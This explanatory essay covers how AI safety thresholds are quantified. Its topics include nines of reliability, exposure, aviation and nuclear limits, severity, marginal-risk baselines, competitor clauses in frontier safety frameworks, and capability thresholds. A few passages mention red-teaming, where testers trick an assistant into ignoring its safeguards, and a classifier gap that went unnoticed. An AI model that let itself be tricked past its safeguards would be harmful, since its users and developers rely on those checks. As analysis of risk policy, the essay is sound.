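Halving the assistant's failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 raises its safety from 4.0 nines to 4.3 and cuts the expected number of harmful answers in a month from 100 to 50. Tao gives the example of seat belts, which roughly halve the death rate in car accidents and so add about 0.3 nines. An extra filter that stopped nine in ten of the assistant's harmful answers would add one nine.

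Tao argues for the unit because percentages look too similar in the range where safety decisions are made. Success rates of 98% and 99% look almost equal, but they differ by 0.3 nines, because a system at 99% fails half as often as one at 98%. Rates of 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01 nines. Nines also convert easily into a waiting time, since a system with k nines takes an average of 10^k tries to reach its first failure. An assistant that just meets R2 and handles a million requests a month would have one seriously harmful request about every seven hours.

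Risk can also be stated in log odds or micromorts. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses them to compare safety standards from several fields. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. According to Gizmodo's *Yes, there is such a thing as a "unit" of death*, the decision analyst Ronald A. Howard of Stanford University wanted a way to break fatal risks into small units.

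| Failure probability | Nines | Log odds of success | Micromorts, if failure means death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 100 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 50 |

For rare failures, nines and log odds are practically the same number. They differ near even chances, where log odds have the advantage of symmetry, since swapping success and failure only changes the sign. Micromorts are linear, so halving the risk halves the micromorts. But they apply only to death, and most of the harms R2 covers are not deaths.

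Some early readers of Tao's proposal found it overly complex. This is a serious concern because many people misread logarithmic scales. A fall from 3.0 nines to 2.5 sounds minor, but the risk has tripled, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Tao replied that nines let people add and subtract where they would otherwise multiply and divide. That helps the engineer who does the calculation more than the customer who reads the result. It is better to state a published requirement as "1 in 10,000 requests" and use nines only in the calculations behind it.

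Rounding is another reason to publish the probability. Tao rounds to the nearest tenth of a nine because estimates of risk are rarely more accurate than that. But 3.95 nines rounds to 4.0, even though it allows 112 harmful requests a month and R2 allows 100.

### "Safer", "one nine safer" and "twice as safe"

Whether a statement about degrees makes sense depends on the kind of scale it uses. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

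On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order matters, so any renumbering that keeps the order will do. On an interval scale, the differences matter too. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying and then adding a constant. The zero is a convention, so calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C is meaningless. A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only permitted change is multiplication, as from feet to inches. Solt (2014), in *Measurement scales in natural language*, matches these scales with English phrases. "Taller" needs only an ordinal scale, "695 feet taller" needs an interval scale, and "twice as tall" needs a ratio scale.

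To say that one thing is "safer" than another, we only need to rank them. Risk ratings such as "very low" and "low" give a ranking, but not how far apart the ratings are. If someone numbered a company's ratings from 1 to 4 and averaged them over several kinds of risk, the result would depend on the numbers chosen.

"One nine safer" states a difference in nines, which are logarithms, and Stevens permits logarithms only for quantities on a ratio scale. Failure probability is on a ratio scale, because zero means that failure never happens and 2 in 10,000 is twice 1 in 10,000. A rating of "low" is not on a ratio scale, so anyone who wants to convert it into nines has to replace it with a probability first.

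"Twice as safe" is ambiguous. For an assistant with a 99.99% success rate (four nines), most people would probably take it to mean half the failure probability, or about 4.3 nines. It could also mean eight nines, which would cut the failure probability to 1 in 100 million. It can't mean twice the success rate, because that would exceed 100%. The phrase sounds natural, but that doesn't guarantee that safety has a ratio scale. Solt points out that "twice as beautiful" is fine while "2.14 times as beautiful" is strange, although a ratio scale would support both. "2.14 times as safe" is similarly strange until the speaker says which quantity to divide.

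| Claim about the new assistant | Its failure probability, if the old one's is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| safer | anything below 1 in 10,000 |
| half as likely to fail | 1 in 20,000 |
| one nine safer | 1 in 100,000 |
| twice as many nines | 1 in 100,000,000 |

### What exposure does to four nines

The company that runs the assistant may think of R2 as 100 expected failures a month. A small business that sends the assistant 1,000 requests is likely to care about something else, the chance that it will suffer any failure at all. If requests are independent, that chance is

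1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Four nines per request have become roughly one nine per thousand requests. Tao gives a rule of thumb for this conversion: over m independent repetitions, subtract log₁₀ m from the number of nines.

| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Nines | Nines by Tao's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 2.0 | 2 |
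| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.0 | −2 |

The rule breaks down once failure becomes likely. It can then give a negative number of nines, which is impossible, and Tao suggests reading that result as a warning that failure is almost certain. The rule also works in reverse. To have a 90% chance of getting through a month without a harmful request, the company would need one nine for the month, and so about seven nines per request.

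Changing the exposure changes every system's number of nines by the same amount, as long as failures stay rare. A gap of one nine per request is still a gap of about one nine per thousand requests, and a system with half the failure probability of another still has about half. But the ratio between their numbers of nines changes. Assistants with eight and four nines per request have about five and one per thousand requests, so the first goes from having twice as many nines as the second to about five times as many, although neither assistant has changed. By Stevens's test, the ratio of nines is therefore a poor way to compare systems.

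The assumption that failures are independent matters a great deal. Tao imagines a workforce in which most people perform a task perfectly however often they repeat it, while a few untrained people always fail. Repetition then doesn't reduce the number of nines, because the same people fail every time. An assistant could behave like this too. Suppose that it harms 1 user in 10,000 on every request and never harms anyone else, and that each month 1,000 new users send 1,000 requests each. It has four nines per request and an expected 100 failures a month, just as it would if failures were independent. But the chance of a month without harm is about 90%, instead of practically zero, and most of the other months have 1,000 failures.

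### Thresholds from aviation and nuclear power

Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, any failure condition that would be catastrophic for an airliner must be "extremely improbable". The FAA defines this as an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion or less per flight hour, and it may accept up to 3 in a billion as "on the order of" 1 in a billion.

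The limit of 1 in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore limited the total rate from these causes to 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Checking the total for every aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 1 in a billion. This figure is therefore per flight hour and per failure condition. The FAA adds that its values are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated 1 in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur or if a single fault could cause it.

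Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states risk per year. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets two levels for each kind of risk. The regulator regards a risk above the upper level as unacceptable, and inspectors stop asking for improvements when a risk is below the lower level. For any one person's risk of death from a radiation accident, the levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year (100 micromorts and 1 micromort). For an accident that kills 100 people or more, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

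| Limit | Number | Counted over | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | one flight hour, for each failure condition | multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft |
| ONR, individual | 1 in 10,000 | one year, for each person | death from a radiation accident |
| ONR, societal | 1 in 100,000 | one year, for each site | 100 or more deaths from radiation |
| R2 | 1 in 10,000 | one request | "serious harm", undefined |

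The FAA's limit for aviation and ONR's upper level for an individual in nuclear power can permit nearly the same yearly risk to one person, even though the FAA's number is 100,000 times smaller. For example, a pilot might fly 800 hours a year in an aircraft with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the FAA's limit. If every such failure would kill the pilot, the yearly risk is 800 × 100 × 1 in a billion, or 0.8 in 10,000, which is just under ONR's level of 1 in 10,000.

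R2 and ONR's individual limit have the opposite problem, since they use the same number but permit very different levels of risk. Someone who sends the assistant ten requests a day sends 3,650 a year. If the harm falls on the person who asks, and requests are independent, an assistant that just meets R2 gives that person a 31% chance of serious harm within the year, compared with ONR's limit of 0.01% a year for death.

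Even one industry can use several denominators. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics are given per million flights, departures or flight hours. An airline with long routes will look better per hour than per departure because each of its flights lasts many hours. Expressing every threshold in nines or log odds, as *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* does, makes the numbers easier to read but does not give them a common denominator.

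Averaging risk over a long period can also hide a short period of high risk. For example, an assistant could exceed R2's limit in January but meet it over the year. ONR expects operators to justify periods of heightened risk separately, and averaging over a longer period is not enough. An AI requirement could address this by limiting risk per day as well as per month.

### Severity is a second scale

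The arithmetic so far treats failure as a single kind of event, but harms differ in size as well as in probability. The FAA sets stricter limits for worse effects, and its figure of 1 in a billion applies to the worst.

| FAA class | Typical effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour, in round figures |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
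| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

ONR has similar schedules for radiation doses. An accident that gives someone outside the site a dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts may happen at most once in 10 years at any one facility. The limit is once in 100 years for 10 to 100 millisieverts, and once in 1,000 years for 100 to 1,000.

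The two regulators measure severity on different kinds of scale. ONR uses dose, which is on a ratio scale, so one can multiply it by frequency. At the top of each of these bands the product is the same, an average of 1 millisievert a year, so ONR requires a tenfold lower frequency for each tenfold increase in dose. The FAA uses classes that are only ordinal. Each step up in severity requires a hundredfold lower probability, but the guidance does not specify how many minor failures would be as bad as one catastrophe, so one cannot calculate expected harm from the class names.

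A risk threshold can take account of severity in two ways. The simpler is a cutoff, such as ONR's "100 or more" deaths. The rewritten version of R2 has one too, at a hospital admission or a loss above $10,000. The other is a curve, which sets a limit F(s) for every level of severity s:

for every s, P(harm of severity s or worse) ≤ F(s)

A cutoff tests only one point on this curve. Suppose assistant A causes a loss above $10,000 once in 10,000 requests but never a loss above $20,000. Assistant B causes losses above $10,000 half as often, but one in a thousand of its failures kills someone. Few people would choose B, even though it has 4.3 nines on the rewritten R2 and A has 4.0.

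A is worse than B at the lower severity and better at the higher one. Whether A is safer depends on how much a death counts against a financial loss. With two scales, then, "safer" alone may not rank the systems. If A were at least as good as B at every severity and better at one, we could call it safer without weighing deaths against financial losses.

Choosing a curve also shows how much more safety a team has to demand against the worst outcomes. Suppose the company adopts ONR's upper level for accidents that kill 100 people or more, which is 1 in 100,000 per year, or five nines, and applies it to the assistant as a whole. The assistant handles 12 million requests a year, so by Tao's rule each request would need another 7.1 nines, or about 12.1 in total. The same assistant would need four nines against a $10,000 loss and twelve against a disaster, and no feasible number of test requests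 could confirm twelve.

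## Safer than what: baselines and marginal risk

A safety team may be able to find out whether its new assistant is riskier than the old one even if no feasible number of test requests can confirm twelve nines. R3 requires only that the new assistant be no riskier, so the team doesn't have to establish how small either risk is. But it does have to choose what to compare the new assistant with, and how much riskier than that baseline the new assistant may be.

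### Percent and percentage points

People often loosen a requirement like R3 by allowing the new system to be slightly riskier. Let r_new and r_old be the new and old assistants' probabilities of serious harm per request, and suppose r_old is 1 in 10,000.

| The new assistant must be ... | Formula | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no riskier than the old one | r_new ≤ r_old | up to 1 in 10,000 |
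| less risky than the old one | r_new < r_old | below 1 in 10,000 |
| at most 1 percentage point riskier | r_new − r_old ≤ 0.01 | up to 101 in 10,000 |
| at most 10 percent riskier | r_new ≤ 1.1 × r_old | up to 1.1 in 10,000 |

A reader could easily confuse the last two in a contract, but the limit in percentage points would allow harmful requests to rise from 100 to 10,100 a month.

When the baseline risk is high, the limit in percentage points can be the stricter one. Suppose testers trick the old assistant into ignoring its safeguards in 20% of attempts and the new one in 21.5%.

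| Old risk | New risk | "At most 1 percentage point riskier" | "At most 10 percent riskier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | met (0.02 points) | not met (200 percent) |
| 20% | 21.5% | not met (1.5 points) | met (7.5 percent) |

A limit stated in percent is always at least as strict as one stated in the same number of percentage points. Ten percent of a probability can't be more than 10 percentage points, because the probability can't be more than 100%.

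The difference between two risks also depends heavily on exposure. Risks of 0.01% and 0.03% per request are 0.02 percentage points apart, but over a thousand independent requests they become 9.5% and 25.9%, which are 16.4 points apart. The ratio changes much less, from 3 to about 2.7. A limit in percentage points therefore means little without a stated exposure.

Differences and ratios can also rank real results in opposite orders. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers. In Phoenix, its cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 for humans. In Los Angeles, the figures were 0.86 and 2.49. The reduction was larger in Phoenix as a percentage (71% against 65%) but larger in Los Angeles as a difference (1.63 crashes per million miles against 1.39). The difference is the better guide to where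 another million miles would prevent more injuries.

### Which human driver?

British law requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles with two aims, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first baseline is a kind of driver, and the second is the road system without the vehicles. A vehicle could meet the first aim and fail the second if many people used it instead of the train, because the extra traffic could increase road injuries.

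The legal benchmark for human driving is "careful and competent", according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. This is a higher standard than the average, because the worst drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 12 per million. The average is then 3. A vehicle with a rate of 2.5 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one, and the best drivers would have a rate below 2. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons can hide differences in experience, impairment and driving conditions.

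Nobody records how many miles careful drivers drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. The draft British principles describe behaviour instead. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists themes such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. Inspectors can test for these behaviours, but someone still has to show that a vehicle that behaves this way also crashes less.

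Waymo's researchers have tried simulating a good driver with their NIEON model, which represents someone who is never impaired and is always watching the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system* that no such driver exists. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which another road user did something sudden. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and the model prevented 10. That is a promising result against a demanding baseline, but a difference of two conflicts is small. The simulations also tested only how each driver responded once a conflict had begun, because the model copied Waymo's driving up to that point.

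Developers can also make a simulated human driver stricter or more lenient. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, a 2022 account of Waymo's method, likens changing the model's response time to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD ("Reference Driver"), which also anticipates hazards and chooses between braking and swerving. A company that builds its own baseline has an interest in making it easy to beat. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least examine how well ReD drives.

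### How Waymo built its human baseline

Waymo's main comparison is with real human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, so its rate is 82% lower. For crashes that cause a serious injury or a death, its rate is 95% lower.

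Nobody could simply look up the figure of 3.77. Waymo's researchers built it as follows:

1. They took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's service uses, leaving out freeways.
3. They counted crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars collide after 100 miles each, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Against the first figure, a robotaxi that crashed once in 100 miles would wrongly look twice as dangerous as the humans.
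4. They raised the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.
5. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crash rates tend to be higher in dense parts of a city.

The fourth step favours Waymo, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the researchers could not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

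The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this choice by saying that the comparison is meant to measure its effect on the status quo. The choice is reasonable for that purpose, and it hardly affects the conclusion, because a driver with half the average rate of injury crashes would still have almost three times as many per mile as Waymo's cars. Insurance data also support this conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

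An independent study found broadly similar results. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reviewed reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

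The two studies differ much more on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer. Both can be right, because IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles in several cities, while Waymo counted injury crashes over a longer period. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgments about which crashes are reportable may also have affected the IIHS figure. Both results support the claim "safer than human drivers in San Francisco", but only Waymo's supports "at least 50% safer".

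Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, so the comparison does not show that this month's version is as safe as the average of the earlier ones. Waymo also says the comparison is not meant to show that its cars are "safe enough", a claim it makes in a separate safety case before each release.

Extra driving could in principle cancel the benefit, which matters for a baseline like the second British one. Waymo argues that total miles driven would have to rise by more than 80% for this to happen. Its case would be stronger if its cars replaced human driving, because more than five Waymo miles would have to replace each human mile before injury crashes rose. If the cars replaced bus trips or walking, however, even the first extra mile could add risk.

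### Marginal risk before and after AI

For general-purpose AI, developers often use a comparative called marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline. The baseline is usually a state of the world:

marginal risk of model m = risk(world with m) − risk(baseline world)

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate marginal risk. Analysts first use historical rates, case studies and expert judgment to quantify a harmful scenario, such as a cyberattack, as it would unfold without large language models. They then estimate how much risk the models would add.

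A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen (2025), separates two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose the yearly probability of a certain attack was 10 in 10,000 with 2023 technology, is 50 in 10,000 with today's models, and will be 55 in 10,000 after a new release. The release's marginal risk is then 45 in 10,000 against the pre-AI baseline and 5 in 10,000 against the post-AI baseline.

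| Baseline | Marginal risk of the new release | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI (2023 technology) | 45 in 10,000 | 450 |
| Post-AI (today's models) | 5 in 10,000 | 10 |

Both rows are correct. The post-AI figure estimates what the developer would prevent by withholding this one model, while the pre-AI figure also includes the effect of earlier models. A developer can reasonably use the first to decide on a release, but the public also needs the second to know how much risk AI has added in total. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommended that they do so.

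### When a competitor is less careful

A competitor's model is a particularly controversial post-AI baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed the safety frameworks that 13 AI organisations had published by October 2025. It found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

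| Company | Role of other models in its framework, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because its own added risk would be "small". |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards in a similar case, but only if this did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. |
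| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model meets the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

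The reasoning behind such clauses is that if a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's expensive safeguards may prevent very little. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gains no extra advantage from using both. The company also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when it may struggle to assess its own.

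The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a competitor's assistant gives dangerous health advice, removing the safeguards from a second assistant exposes a second group of users to such advice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

They also fear a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline for everyone. OpenAI's clause partly guards against this. The company promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, so a company that followed the clause could approach the lowest level in the industry but not fall below it. The version of Anthropic's clause that Williams and colleagues quote makes no such promise, but it commits the company to acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act.

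Meta's wording has a different problem when two companies each release a model that is sufficient for the same attack. If either model were removed, the other would still make the attack possible, so neither is essential and neither meets the threshold. Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in law, in which a worker gets cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could say that its own negligence made no difference. Some courts would still hold all the operators liable, which seems the better approach for AI developers too.

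### How a moving baseline drifts

Even a company that ignores its competitors can let risk grow by comparing each release with the one before. Suppose that every new version of the assistant may be at most 10 percent riskier than the last. After n releases, the limit is

r_n ≤ 1.1ⁿ × r_0

where r_0 is the original assistant's risk. Ten releases allow 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59 times the original risk. If the limit instead refers to the original assistant every time, no release can exceed 1.1 times its risk.

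| Release | Highest risk if the baseline is the previous release | Highest risk if the baseline is the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 in 10,000 | 1.00 in 10,000 |
| 1st | 1.10 in 10,000 | 1.10 in 10,000 |
| 5th | 1.61 in 10,000 | 1.10 in 10,000 |
| 10th | 2.59 in 10,000 | 1.10 in 10,000 |
| 25th | 10.83 in 10,000 | 1.10 in 10,000 |

With a moving baseline, the assistant could go from 100 harmful requests a month to 259 by the tenth release, and to more than 1,000 by the 25th, without breaking the rule. A company could also get a large increase in risk past its reviewers by splitting it across releases. The reviewers would reject a release 2.59 times as risky as the last, but would have to accept ten smaller increases that reached the same level.

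The same thing can happen across an industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the overall risk from AI grow exponentially. It describes comparing each downloadable model only with the one before it as a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns more broadly that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management, and may even undermine it.

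One advantage of a moving baseline is that it can preserve improvements. If the third release halves the risk, a fixed baseline would let the fourth double it. A better rule is that each release may be at most 10 percent riskier than the safest earlier version, including the original. This never allows more than 1.1 times the original risk, and the limit becomes stricter whenever a release is safer than all earlier versions. One drawback is that a lucky test result could make a version look safer than it was and set a limit that later versions can't meet.

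Risk can drift upward over successive releases only if each comparison allows some increase. "No riskier than" is transitive, so if C is no riskier than B and B is no riskier than A, then C is no riskier than A. Ten releases that each truly met R3 would therefore leave the risk no higher than it began.

"Not noticeably riskier than" is not transitive. Suppose auditors can notice an increase in risk only if it is more than 0.3 in 10,000, and versions A, B and C have risks of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in 10,000. B is not noticeably riskier than A, and C is not noticeably riskier than B, but C is noticeably riskier than A. This is the sorites argument again, applied to software releases. The companies' words "small" and "meaningfully" could allow risk to build up over successive releases in the same way.

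Every test has a smallest increase in risk that it can reliably detect, so a company that tries to enforce R3 exactly will end up enforcing "not noticeably riskier than". It can limit how much risk builds up across releases by testing each one against the original as well as the previous version, since small increases eventually add up to a total large enough for the auditors to detect.

### The case for comparatives

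Transport safety rules have long used comparisons. Williams and colleagues cite a European principle called GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. French rules for trams, metros and similar systems use a close relative called GAME, "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG's official guide, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), traces GAME to a 2017 decree. According to Railway News' *The Safety Validators*, European railway rules also accept comparison with a similar reference system as one of three ways to show safety, along with following codes of practice and estimating the risk explicitly.

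GAMAB is a stricter precedent than some AI developers' clauses. It has the form of R3, with no allowance that can accumulate, and it compares a new system with the state of the art rather than the least careful competitor.

Comparisons are useful in practice mainly because some unknown quantities cancel. In the earlier model of misuse, expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that each succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. If N and h are the same for both assistants, the ratio of their expected harms is P_new / P_old. Testers can estimate that ratio without knowing how many attempts there will be or how much harm each success would do. The difference in expected harm is N × h × (P_new − P_old), so checking a limit on the difference still requires estimates of N and h. If a more capable assistant attracts more attempts, N doesn't cancel in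 the ratio either.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace. To measure the absolute risk of either one, evaluators need to know the correct outcomes, which are often expensive, delayed or impossible to know. A comparison also fits the decision being made. A flaw shared by two assistants gives a hospital no reason to choose one over the other.

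Critics reply that a comparison with a bad baseline proves little. Streetsblog USA, in a headline, calls the human driver's safety bar "way too low", and R3 would let a company replace one dangerous assistant with another. Supporters can answer that rejecting a slightly safer system keeps the more dangerous one in use, which is a good answer unless the company could withdraw both. GAMAB works in railways largely because they have an established state of the art to match.

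A baseline may also be poorly measured. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that the human baselines in AI evaluations need more rigour and transparency. But some measurement errors cancel in a comparison. If auditors miss half the harm from each assistant, the ratio between the two is still correct. If the new assistant's mistakes are more subtle and the auditors miss more of them, the ratio makes it look safer than it is.

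Some risks have no useful baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because they cannot happen without AI. Their baseline risk is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk, and a limit of "at most 10 percent riskier" permits no risk. A developer that wants to allow even a tiny probability of such an event has to state an absolute limit.

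R3 is therefore most useful with both a fixed baseline and an absolute limit. The rewritten R2 already specifies the harmful event, the period, the conditions of use and the absolute limit of 1 in 10,000. A rewritten R3 adds that a request to version 2.3 is no more likely to cause such harm than a request to version 1.9 would be in the same month and under the same conditions. An outside auditor will test both versions on the same random sample of requests, use an agreed method to judge which answers would lead to such harm, and state the smallest increase the test could reliably detect. Later versions must meet the same two limits. The company must therefore keep version 1.9 working after retiring it, because people's requests will change and the auditor will need to run that version on the new requests.

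## Thresholds in AI safety frameworks and laws

The rewritten R2 and R3 are far more detailed than most requirements that AI developers and lawmakers have published. Developers mostly set theirs out in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for preventing the most advanced models from causing a catastrophe. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and regulators have begun to rely on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that calls for such a framework. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

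### One clause from each document

The table below breaks down one clause from each of seven documents. Four are the 2025 versions of company frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The other three are SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended after the legislature first passed it, and the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice.

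| Document | Quantity | Exposure | Standard or baseline | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction | none | "significantly help" | the company's own assessment |
| OpenAI | ability to help novices create known biological or chemical threats | none | "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 | the company's tests, reviewed by an internal group |
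| Google DeepMind | harm added by helping with cyberattacks | none | "severe scale" | the company's tests, with an earlier alert level |
| xAI | share of restricted queries that the model answers | queries in a test | less than 1 in 20 | the company's tests |
| EU Code | level of a large-scale ("systemic") risk | left to the developer | the developer's own "measurable" tiers, with a safety margin | the developer's evaluations, reported to the EU's AI Office |
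| SB 53 | risk of contributing to a catastrophe | a single incident, over no stated period | "foreseeable and material" | thresholds that the developer defines and publishes |
| RAISE Act | much the same as SB 53 | much the same | much the same | much the same |

None of the seven clauses sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm. The California and New York clauses quantify the harm but describe its probability only as "foreseeable and material". A developer and a regulator could agree that an incident was catastrophic and still disagree about whether the risk beforehand had been "material".

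xAI's clause is the easiest to check. It has a number, a denominator and a strict inequality, and anyone with the test queries could run it. But it limits how often the model answers, and most answers to restricted queries presumably harm no one. The limit is also looser than it looks. If a model answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted queries, and the answers are independent, someone who sends 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

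OpenAI's baseline has the advantage of being fixed. A company could test the clause by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the tools of 2021, then comparing their plans. But the clause does not define how much better the first group would have to do for the help to count as "meaningful".

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule. Its 2025 bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. "Unreasonable risk" is a positive form like R1, but courts have long experience of deciding what is reasonable, and in effect a judge supplies the standard for each case. That works tolerably well for compensating people after an accident, but is much less useful to an engineer who has to decide whether to release a model.

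### How a capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold

Most of the company clauses are capability thresholds, since abilities are easier to measure than risk.

Suppose that a company will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that criminals use its assistant to cause $1 billion in damage. It gives each version a hacking test and holds back any version that scores 60 or more. For a version m, the two limits are:

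Risk threshold: risk(m) ≤ 1 in 10,000 per year

Capability threshold: score(m) < 60

A version that passes the test meets the risk threshold only if two assumptions are true. Risk has to rise with the score, so that no version scoring below 60 is riskier than a version scoring 60. The cutoff also has to come from a risk model, which must show that a version scoring 60 poses a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. If both are true, then for every version that scores below 60:

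risk(m) ≤ risk at a score of 60 ≤ 1 in 10,000

Risk depends on a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities, which is a problem for the first assumption. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Such a gap can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. A capability threshold therefore has to hold the safeguards fixed, or the company needs a separate limit for them.

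The second assumption fails if the cutoff is in the wrong place. Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low because its models could not automate research in any field. METR objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before it fully automated the work, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. A cutoff at full automation would miss that risk.

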